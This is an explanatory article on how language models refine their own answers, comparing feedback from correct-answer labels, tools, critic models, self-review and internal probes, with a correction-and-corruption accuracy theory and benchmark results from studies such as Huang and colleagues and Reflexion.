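# When language models need correct-answer labels to improve their own outputs, and what can replace them

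## How refinement works and where its feedback comes from

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer one word or word fragment at a time. In refinement, the model writes an answer, receives feedback on it, and revises it, one or more times. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Several research groups published versions of refinement in 2023, and by 2026 it was routine in agents, which are systems that let a language model plan and act through software tools. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes loops of checking and repair as a standard way to correct faulty plans in programming, mathematics and tool use. The results depend heavily on the feedback, and sources of feedback differ considerably in cost and reliability.

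A school arithmetic problem gives a simple example of the procedure. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest for her party, because a quarter of the guests will not turn up. She has invited 16 friends, and the bags cost $2 each. How much will she spend? *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces in full an attempt by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The model took a quarter off the guest list, which left 12, then multiplied 12 by 0.75 and got 9 bags and $18, so it had allowed for the absent guests twice. The researchers then sent a fixed instruction: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model wrote that it had found a mistake, recalculated the number of bags as 16 × 3/4 = 12, and got $24. When asked for an improved final answer, it repeated $24, which is correct.

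The model reached the right figure even though its critique was wrong. The model identified its error as the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, but that statement comes straight from the question.

### The loop

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into an initial response, feedback and refinement. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares these parts to a patient, a doctor's diagnosis and a treatment. In its notation, a language model M turns a task x into an output y. A critic C takes the task and output and returns feedback, f = C(x, y). A refiner R takes the task, output and feedback and returns a new output, y′ = R(x, y, f). One model can fill all three roles under different instructions, as GPT-3.5 did with the gift bags, or separate programs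 can fill them.

Some refinement methods skip the written feedback and ask the model directly for a better version. Others correct individual reasoning steps while the model is still writing. A rival technique, self-consistency, has the model answer the same question many times and takes the majority answer. Kamoi and colleagues leave it out of the definition because it involves no rewriting.

Every loop also needs a rule for stopping. Wu and colleagues describe a deployed system that must choose after each round whether to commit to the current version or repair it again. The system has no direct way to check whether that version is valid. It has only its past drafts and the verdicts on them, and a verdict may be wrong whether it accepts or rejects a draft.

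### Where the feedback comes from

The cleanest source of feedback is a ground-truth label, a record of whether an answer is correct, obtained independently of the model. The label usually comes from comparing the output with a reference answer, such as the $24 in a textbook's answer key. When labels decide which answers the model revises and when it stops, the procedure is called oracle-guided refinement. Kamoi and colleagues class it as unrealistic, and Huang and colleagues explain that anyone who already has the answer has little need for a model to find it.

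Tools can check a model's output at the time of use, without an answer key. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent fixing a reported fault in a software project. The agent writes a patch, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages, criticises its patch and revises it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that give more detailed feedback, including a debugger that tracks variables' values at chosen points in a run, and a formal verifier that checks code against a mathematical specification and returns an error message tied to the place where the check failed. Such tools exist only for some tasks. The model also has to interpret their output, and Tayal and colleagues note that it may misidentify the cause of an error even when the error report is accurate.

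Another model can act as the critic. In *SAFE* (2026), a method for questions whose answers combine several facts, a separate verifier compares each reasoning step with the supplied evidence and sends back feedback when a step fails. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar system for research mathematics, Rethlas, in which one agent writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and a second checks it and returns comments for revision. Another agent, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

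*Turing Agent* (2026) emphasizes the difference between these two kinds of check when it describes two other mathematical systems, Danus and Ansatz, which accept intermediate claims based on a language model's review. Lean rejects proofs with gaps that a reviewing model might miss, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician intended.

The simplest way to get feedback on a model's answer is to have the same model review it. Huang and colleagues call refinement with no other feedback intrinsic self-correction. The hope is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. But if the model made the error because it lacked some knowledge, it will still lack that knowledge when it reviews the answer.

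Finally, feedback can come from signals that the model never puts into words. Most of the 19 refinement methods that Yang and colleagues tabulate use written critiques, scores or the results of running something, but one uses the model's internal confidence and another its internal uncertainty. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) is a method of this type. It estimates uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and starts a second pass when the uncertainty is high. The model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce those probabilities, are also internal signals.

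### The three jobs of a label

All these sources are verifiers, in the broad sense of anything that judges an output. Their judgements can serve three purposes, which are easy to confuse because a single experiment often uses the same label for more than one.

One use of labels is gating, which means deciding whether to revise each answer. In a second example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats 2 a day and they cost $5 for four. It correctly answered $75. Given the same instruction to find problems, the model reported one, multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15, the number of four-packs, and changed its answer to $37.50. With a label, the loop would have stopped at the correct first answer, while the gift-bag answer would still have gone on to revision. Huang and colleagues traced the gains in some earlier studies to this use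 of labels.

Selection means choosing among candidates, which can be independent answers or successive drafts of one answer. A yes/no label works well when some candidates are right and others are wrong, but it cannot rank two candidates that both pass, and it does not help when all of them fail. A numerical score allows finer distinctions. Pan and colleagues describe a method called Self-Verification that scores every candidate answer and keeps the one with the highest score.

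A bare label contributes little to diagnosis, or identifying what is wrong. The verdict "incorrect" on Christina's $18 does not show whether the model misread the question, multiplied incorrectly or made an allowance twice. Pan and colleagues make the same criticism of scores in general, which often have too little detail to guide a correction. Written feedback can be more detailed, and they cite the example of PEER, an editing system whose suggestions include "remove unsourced claim".

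Multiple-choice questions are a partial exception, because a label meant only to decide whether the model tries again can also reveal part of the answer. Each "wrong" rules out one option. Huang and colleagues used some questions with five options, where a model that never repeated a rejected choice would reach the right one after at most four such verdicts, even if it understood nothing about its mistakes.

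### Two early designs

Two systems from March 2023 set the pattern for much of the later work, and they divide these jobs differently.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used a single model to write, critique and revise. The model has separate prompts for the first draft, the feedback and the revision, each with a few worked examples. The researchers wanted the feedback to be "actionable", meaning it contains a concrete step likely to improve the output, and "specific", meaning it points to particular phrases. In one example, the model has written a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the code is slow because it uses brute force and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and the next draft uses the formula. Each revision prompt contains all earlier drafts and feedback, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. Refinement ends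 after a set number of rounds, at most four in the main experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop.

In this design, the model uses its critique to decide whether an answer needs revision and to identify what is wrong with it, and on some tasks also to choose which attempt to keep. When the task was to invent an acronym for a title, the model scored each attempt on qualities such as ease of pronunciation and relation to the title. A new attempt could gain on one quality and lose on another, so the system kept the attempt with the highest total rather than the last one. For mathematics, Madaan and colleagues also tried a version that used the correct label so that only wrong answers were revised, though the model still wrote the critiques itself.

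In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an Actor attempts the task and an Evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a Self-Reflection model uses the record of the attempt and its score to write a short lesson. The lesson goes into a memory of between one and three lessons, which the Actor reads before trying again.

The Evaluator varied by task, so the results reflect different kinds of feedback. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it checked whether the answer exactly matched the reference answer, so the loop was oracle-guided. For ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Shinn and colleagues tried both a language model's judgement and a simple rule that triggered reflection if the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. For programming,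 the model wrote up to six of its own unit tests, which are small checks that a function returns the expected output for a given input. Those tests are actually executed, but if the model misunderstands the problem, they can contain the same mistake.

In one ALFWorld example, a model turned a failure signal into a written lesson. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2, tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there, and failed. The environment provided only one bit of information, so the model had to diagnose the mistake itself. It wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1 and proposed going there first. On the next trial, the agent did so and succeeded.

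A model's retry can succeed even when its diagnosis of the earlier failure is wrong. Asked which profession the writers John Lanchester and Alan Dean Foster share, the model answered "novelist and screenwriter", which the grader rejected. In its reflection, the model blamed its failure on falsely assuming that the two had the same profession, though they do and the question presupposed it. It then answered "novelist", which the grader accepted.

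### Three kinds of task

How much of this feedback is available depends on what counts as a good answer. The gift-bag problem has a reference answer, and a program can compare any output with it. HotpotQA questions also have reference answers, but exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

Other tasks have no single right answer but do have a checkable rule. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues asked models to write a sentence that uses every word on a list. Many sentences would qualify, and a program can easily find any missing words. Writing code that must pass a set of tests and writing proofs that must pass Lean are tasks of the same type. However, these checks miss any error the rule doesn't cover. One example in the *Self-Refine* prompts has the words "animal", "catch", "horse", "lasso" and "ride", and the sentence "The horse catches the lasso and rides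 on it." A word check finds that "animal" is missing but not that horses cannot catch lassos.

An open-ended task, such as writing an essay, a report or a single line of conversation, has many acceptable outputs and no cheap automatic check of quality. In one of the *Self-Refine* experiments, a person mentioned an interest in table tennis, and the model replied that it was not very good at the game but was sure it was a great way to socialise and stay active. The critique scored this reply 20 out of 30 across ten qualities and faulted it for containing no information about table tennis. An answer key could not have settled whether that critique was fair. Madaan and colleagues evaluated such outputs with blind comparisons by people and with an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades text, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric.

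Long factual explanations fall between these types. A reader can check each date or name in a source, with some effort, but no reference settles which facts the explanation should include. A single piece of work can also involve both types. Tests can check whether a program returns the right output, but whether its code is readable is an open-ended question.

### Activations, probes and steering

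When no tool or answer key is available, one remaining place to look for feedback is inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The lists pass through a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer updates every list, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" differs depending on whether the earlier text was about rivers or money. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats.

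The lists in between are the activations, also called hidden states. The model computes new activations for each text using the same weights. Activations can hold information that never appears in the model's output. Using them requires access to the running model, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by its own coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. To build a correctness probe, researchers fit the coefficients on answers they already know to be right or wrong. The probe therefore needs labels for training but not for use, and it relies on new questions resembling the ones it was trained on.

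The usual measure of such a score is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

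AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten would leave it unchanged, even though a correct answer would then have a score of 0.09. Calibration means that scores match frequencies, so about 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 should be correct. Calibrated scores can still be useless for ranking. If a model gets 60% of questions right, a probe that always returns 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Gating needs both properties to some degree, because it makes decisions by comparing scores to a threshold. Selection needs good ranking among answers to the same question, which is harder than telling easy questions from hard ones.

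A probe has much the same weakness as a label for diagnosing what is wrong with a text, because it outputs only a number. Researchers can apply it token by token to find roughly where the score drops, but the score does not provide the missing fact or the better argument.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas a probe only reads them. A common method adds a fixed list of numbers v, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the activations h at some layer, so that later layers work from h + αv. Researchers can obtain v by averaging the activations over right answers and subtracting the average over wrong ones. The model then continues writing without a critique that it could misread. A small α may have no effect, and a large one can reduce the text to nonsense.

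## Theory: when revising an answer raises accuracy and when it lowers it

In a round of revision, the correction rate c is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the corruption rate γ (gamma) is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. In Huang and colleagues' examples, revision corrects the gift-bag answer and corrupts the yogurt answer. These two rates and the accuracy before revision determine exactly how much accuracy the round gains or loses.

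### A single round

Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right before revision and p₁ the share that are right afterwards. Of the answers that start right, a share 1 − γ stay right. Of the answers that start wrong, a share c become right. Adding the two groups gives

p₁ = p₀(1 − γ) + (1 − p₀)c

and subtracting p₀ from both sides leaves

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ.

The first term on the right is the share of all answers that the revision corrects, and the second is the share that it corrupts. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls the equation an accounting identity rather than an empirical model. It must hold for any set of answers graded by the same right-or-wrong rule before and after revision. Reitich notes that Liu and Meng derived it independently in the same year. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the condition for a gain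 in terms of "repair" and "damage" rates, and notes that the condition can feel tautological by itself. The identity is useful mainly because it shows how strongly the result depends on the starting accuracy.

Revision raises accuracy when (1 − p₀)c is larger than p₀γ, which is the same as

c > γp₀/(1 − p₀).

The multiplier p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right answers for each wrong one. It is 3 at 75% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. To raise accuracy, a revision that corrupts 4% of right answers must correct more than 12% of the wrong ones if the model starts at 75%, and more than 76% if it starts at 95%. At 95%, a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the revision fixes every mistake. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) analyzes yes/no decisions at 90% accuracy, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right. A model that is twice as likely to change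 a wrong answer as a right one still loses accuracy there.

A model whose first answers are mostly wrong can lose a much larger share of its right answers to revision and still become more accurate. In one case from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, changed 19.1% of its right answers to school arithmetic problems into wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points, because only 17.4% of its first answers were right.

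The correction rate, c, may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, in how they set up a problem rather than in the calculations. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. If this hypothesis is right, a better model has both a larger multiplier and a smaller c, so revision is less likely to raise its accuracy.

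### The same 500 problems in two directions

Reitich's main example contains both a large loss and a large gain. Two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved the same 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after reading the other's worked solutions. The new information comes from a second model and the prompt does not ask for a critique, so this is not self-revision, but the same accounting applies.

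Llama alone got 419 problems right, an accuracy of 0.838. When shown Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (c = 0.40) and corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones (γ = 0.27), which lowered its accuracy to 0.674. Even if it had corrected all 81 wrong answers, losing 114 right ones would still have left it worse off.

Mistral alone got 173 problems right, an accuracy of 0.346. When shown Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers (c = 0.80) and corrupted 10 of its 173 right ones (γ = 0.06), which raised its accuracy to 0.852. The starting accuracy and both rates were more favourable here because Mistral had many more mistakes to fix and was reading a better solver's work.

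The rates are therefore properties of a procedure applied to a particular set of tasks, not of a model. In another experiment, Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also contained helper material written by Mistral.

Rates measured on one mix of tasks can also predict accuracy poorly on another. The arithmetic problems had five levels of nesting. When Llama helped Mistral, a single pair of rates for all levels predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 percentage points, provided the mix of levels stayed the same. When the test set contained only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to about 3.8.

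Accuracy alone does not determine the correction and corruption rates. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Reitich points out that this could mean 8 corruptions and no corrections, 17 corruptions and 9 corrections, or anything in between. The correction rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%. When labels guided the procedure, the total rose from 191 to 195. Because the labels kept right answers out of revision, GPT-4 must have made four corrections and no corruptions.

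### Repeated rounds

If c and γ stay the same from one round to the next, the identity also predicts what happens when a model keeps revising. Accuracy after round t depends only on accuracy after the round before:

pₜ = c + (1 − c − γ)pₜ₋₁.

Accuracy stops changing when pₜ equals pₜ₋₁. Solving for that value gives the limit

L = c/(c + γ).

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − c − γ, so that

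pₜ = L − (1 − c − γ)ᵗ(L − p₀).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, where they call 1 − γ the "confidence level" and c the "critique score". They argue that a model is more likely to end with a right answer if it starts with one, so 1 − γ is larger than c and the multiplying factor is between 0 and 1. Accuracy then approaches L from any starting point.

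If c = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, L is 80%. A model that starts at 50% rises to 57.5% after one round and 63.1% after two, while a model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then 85.6%. With more rounds, both approach 80%. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to test whether repeated revision is worthwhile. Apart from a margin for error, revision helps when p₀ is below c/(c + γ), which is the one-round break-even condition rearranged. So if the rates stay constant, a loop that loses accuracy in its first round will not recover it later.

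A perfect verifier changes the limit. It stops the loop from revising right answers, so γ is 0, L is 100%, and

pₜ = 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ(1 − p₀).

With a correction rate of c = 0.2 and a starting accuracy of 90%, accuracy rises to 92% after one round, 96.7% after five and 98.9% after ten. Given enough rounds, accuracy approaches 100% for any correction rate above zero, because the verifier identifies which answers are correct and the model only has to keep producing different attempts.

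This conclusion depends on the assumption that c stays constant. Yang and colleagues justify the assumption for a single question by pointing out that each prompt in their loop contains only the latest answer, so nothing in the prompt indicates the round number. That reasoning does not apply to systems such as *Self-Refine*, whose prompts contain every earlier draft.

Even if each question's chance of correction stays constant from round to round, the average across many questions may not. Imagine 100 wrong answers, of which 50 have a 40% chance of correction in each round and 50 have no chance. The first round corrects 20 of the 100, so c, the share of wrong answers corrected, is 20%. The second corrects 12 of the remaining 80, so c is 15%, and it keeps falling as the fixable errors run out. With perfect labels, this loop ends with 50 wrong answers, whereas a constant c of 20% would eventually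 leave none.

Reitich found this kind of problem in a chain of two different operations. Mistral answered again with Llama's help, then a third model, Qwen 2.5, checked and repaired the result. Multiplying the average rates for each step overestimated final accuracy on one group of problems, pairs of linear equations, by 12.1 percentage points. Using rates specific to that group reduced the error to 1.7 points.

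Yang and colleagues treat the averages over a dataset as constants and support this with measurements on Llama 3 8B, where both changed little from round to round. Their main test covered eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from a single round of revision, used the formula to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with measured accuracy over five rounds. The curves matched closely, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. This is good evidence that measurements from one round can predict accuracy in the next few, at least with their simple prompt, which asked the question again.

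Five rounds are weaker evidence about the limit itself, because they do not show where accuracy would settle after fifty. To test whether the starting accuracy p₀ matters, the researchers replaced the first answers with right or wrong ones so that p₀ ranged from 0% to 100%. Llama 3 8B converged to the same accuracy each time. But the questions stayed the same, so an easier set could still have a different limit.

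The setup of their perfect-verifier test partly guaranteed its result. They stopped revising an answer once it was right and counted it as right in all later rounds, which fixes γ at 0 and leaves only the behaviour of c to test. They did not test loops with real external feedback, and they acknowledge that self-correction may be much more complex than their theory. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, reports that corruption increased as revisions accumulated when models wrote free-form answers.

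### Revising only the answers that look wrong

Without labels, a system can still gate its revisions with an imperfect signal. Suppose the gate flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, and the model revises only what the gate flags. If c and γ are the same for flagged and unflagged answers, the expected change in accuracy is

(1 − p₀)dc − p₀fγ.

Revising every answer corresponds to d = f = 1, and using a perfect label corresponds to d = 1 and f = 0. A gate that flags answers at random has d = f, so it shrinks the gain or loss without changing its direction. To turn a loss into a gain, the gate must flag wrong answers more often than right ones, by a ratio d/f greater than γp₀/((1 − p₀)c).

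In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, with c = 0.2 and γ = 0.05. If it revises everything, it corrects 20 of the 100 wrong answers and corrupts 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. A gate with d = 0.6 and f = 0.1 flags 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Revising only those, the model corrects 12 answers and corrupts 4.5 on average, so accuracy rises to 90.75%. Revision raises accuracy even though most of the flagged answers are right, because d/f is 6 and the break-even ratio is 2.25. With labels, the model corrects 20 answers and corrupts none, which gives 92%. A better gate would not remove the other 80 errors, because the model fails to fix them when it revises.

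The same gate has a different effect if the model starts at 50%:

| Policy | Start at 90% | Start at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 90% | 50% |
| Revise everything | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Gate with d = 0.6, f = 0.1 | 90.75% | 55.75% |
| Perfect labels | 92% | 60% |

At 50%, the gate still beats leaving every answer alone, but it does worse than revising everything, because revision was already helping overall and the gate leaves 40% of the wrong answers unrevised. Zhang therefore argues for comparing any gate with both simple policies. When Zhang trained gates on features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, some did better than revising everything and others did worse. On yes/no reading questions, Qwen2.5 7B started at 80.8%, fell to 72.3% when it revised everything and reached 86.0% with a gate. On questions about cause and correlation, revising everything raised a Qwen3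 coding model from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gated version stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records do not confirm that every gate was tested on data kept out of its training.

The assumption of equal rates is also doubtful. Zhang observes that detecting a wrong answer is a different task from predicting that a revision will help. An answer may look uncertain because the model lacks the necessary knowledge, in which case a second attempt will probably fail too. Right answers that look uncertain may be the ones that revision is most likely to corrupt. Suppose that in the example above, starting from 90%, c is 0.15 instead of 0.2 among flagged answers and γ is 0.10 instead of 0.05. The model now corrects nine answers and corrupts nine, so the gate produces no gain even though it detects errors as well as before.

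Wang and colleagues train small networks on top of a frozen language model to estimate p₀, c and γ for each question, and skip revision when the estimated p₀ reaches c/(c + γ) plus a margin for error. They train the networks on earlier answers and revisions that they have graded, so the method still needs labels during training.

Even when a perfect gate selects all the wrong answers, and only those, for revision, the share that revision corrects (c) depends on the model. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models that were told only whether their first answers were right, and the share of wrong answers they corrected varied from model to model.

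### Choosing among answers: the generation-verification gap

Choosing among several answers avoids having to predict whether a revision will help, but it requires a verifier that can recognise the better answer. Using the model itself as the verifier also relies on the hope that checking its answers is easier than producing them.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this hope into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. A generator f writes many answers to each question, and a verifier g scores them. The scores then reweight the answers, in the simplest case by discarding everything below a threshold. If J stands for the average true quality of a set of answers, the gap is

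gap(f, g) = J(answers after reweighting by g) − J(all answers from f).

When the same model generates and judges the answers, a positive gap means it can use its own judgements to improve its output. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. If accuracy on a question rises from 80% to 84%, the gap is 4 percentage points and the relative gap is 20%.

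Selection raises accuracy under a much weaker condition than revision does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a verifier accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is pa/(pa + (1 − p)b), which is higher than p whenever a is larger than b, even if p is already high. The gate in the earlier example accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If p is 0.9, then of every 100 attempts at the question, 81 right answers and 4 wrong ones pass, for an accuracy of 95.3%. Rejecting a right answer does no harm here because other right answers remain, whereas revising it might make it wrong. But selection helps only on questions the model sometimes gets right, so it can't raise accuracy if the model averages 90% because it always fails the same tenth of the questions.

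Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The researchers tried several methods of judging, including the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score from 1 to 10 with written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between pairs of answers.

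On school arithmetic problems, Qwen-1.5 72B had an accuracy of 74.6% and gaps of 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the form of judgement and the threshold. The smallest model in that family, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. For Qwen-1.5 14B, the form of judgement affected whether accuracy rose or fell. Keeping the answers with the highest probability of "Correct" lowered accuracy by as much as 5.6 points, while judging with written reasoning raised it by about 2 points. With written scores, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute, but the absolute gap did not, partly because stronger models have less room for improvement.

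When Song and colleagues had one model generate answers and a different model verify them, a stronger verifier increased the gap and a stronger generator reduced it. This suggests that stronger models make errors that are harder to spot.

Results on other tasks suggest that checking an answer is not always easier for a model than producing one. On 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen-2 models of all sizes gained less than 1 point from checking their own answers, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues reason that a model either learned the fact or did not, so checking adds little. Even a task that is easy to check in principle can be too hard for a particular model to check. Verifying a completed Sudoku grid takes much less work than solving the puzzle, but on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models benefited from checking. Qwen-2 72B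 solved 8.8% of them and gained 17 points from its own checking, while the 7B version gained nothing.

Song and colleagues also repeatedly retrained models on the answers the models had accepted, which, unlike refinement, changes the weights. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds. The models also produced a narrower range of answers, and their chance of getting at least one right answer in a large number of attempts declined. That decline did not occur when the answers were filtered using ground-truth labels, but it did with a stronger model as verifier, because the verifier still accepted some wrong answers and the retrained model came to repeat them.

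These experiments used models that are now old, but *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own solutions reliably without ground-truth signals. It also describes verification as easier than generation, and the model's developers added practice in checking to its training.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

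Part of the confusion comes from using one name for several gaps. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone cannot remember a name but can pick it from a list. A computational gap arises when checking a solution takes less work than finding one, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating good work and being able to produce it, as when a reader recognises great prose but could not write it. This last gap is hard even to establish, because aesthetic judgements, unlike facts and computations, have no objective answers to measure against.

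Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap by teaching models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari, so they could control exactly how much each model had read about each fact. They wrote 150 facts with ten paraphrases each and trained eight open models (two sizes from each of four families) on the paraphrases. They then tested whether the models could produce the answer, accept the true answer and reject a false one.

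Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. For a time, a model could judge whether a proposed cure was correct at well above chance, but could almost never name the cure itself. The gap usually closed with more training, though the training loss, the standard measure of progress, did not show when it opened or closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

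GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which are real facts that get different amounts of coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If shown both scores, it would accept the true one and reject the false one about 70% of the time. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve recall or overall verification.

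The two groups measured different things, which could explain the apparent conflict between this result and the near-zero gaps on trivia questions. Song and colleagues had models filter their own guesses, which cannot help if none of them is right. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidates themselves, and one of them was always the true answer. A model that can recognise a fact but not recall it could therefore be a useful gate and a poor reviser, with a high d and a low c in the gate formula.

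Recognition also fails when facts change. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on a version with a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new answer and the old one, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. The training text never stated that the old answer was now false, and real news seldom does either.

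GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder version of the same error on weekly music charts. When asked whether a song had held a certain rank in a given week, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held that rank the week before or after than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A verifier with this weakness would let an outdated answer through a gate.

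## Experiments that compare refinement with and without correct-answer labels

Huang and colleagues tested refinement with and without correct-answer labels on three benchmarks where earlier studies had reported large gains from it. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, CommonSenseQA contains five-option questions about everyday situations, and HotpotQA contains questions that each require several facts. Shinn and colleagues had also used HotpotQA for *Reflexion*, but Huang and colleagues had the models answer from memory.

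GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319, 1,221 and 100 questions. GPT-4 was tested on a random sample of 200 questions from each of the two larger sets to limit costs. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds. In the labelled runs, the loop stopped as soon as an answer was right. In the other runs, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

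| Model and benchmark | First answer | With labels | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
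| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy rose in every run with correct-answer labels and in no run without them. The difference was largest for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where one round without labels lowered accuracy by 37.7 percentage points. That round must have made at least about half of the initially correct answers wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this benchmark often look relevant, so telling the model to find problems biases it towards another option.

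Random guessing would also achieve most of the gain that GPT-3.5 made with correct-answer labels on CommonSenseQA. A program that guessed at random among the options not yet rejected would fix a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second. This would fix half of them in total and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

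An arithmetic problem has no short list of options, so the label "wrong" reveals much less about the correct answer. Even there, much of the benefit may come from trying again. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, tested GPT-3.5 with the same labels in two procedures. With three rounds of *Reflexion*, in which the model writes a lesson after each failure, it solved 85.6% of GSM8K problems. With three independent attempts and the labels used to pick a correct one, it solved 84.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, both procedures gave 89.6%. The written lessons helped on some other tasks, and GPT-3.5's average over nine benchmarks was 70.7% with them and 67.3% without.

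In the GPT-4 arithmetic results, labels kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. By Reitich's count, GPT-4 corrected four wrong answers and corrupted no right ones with labels, but corrupted between 8 and 17 without them. If it also corrected four without labels, it corrupted 12, which accounts for the whole difference between the two runs. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B only without labels. Its right answers fell from 124 to 87 in one round, so it must have corrupted at least 37 of the 124, or 30%.

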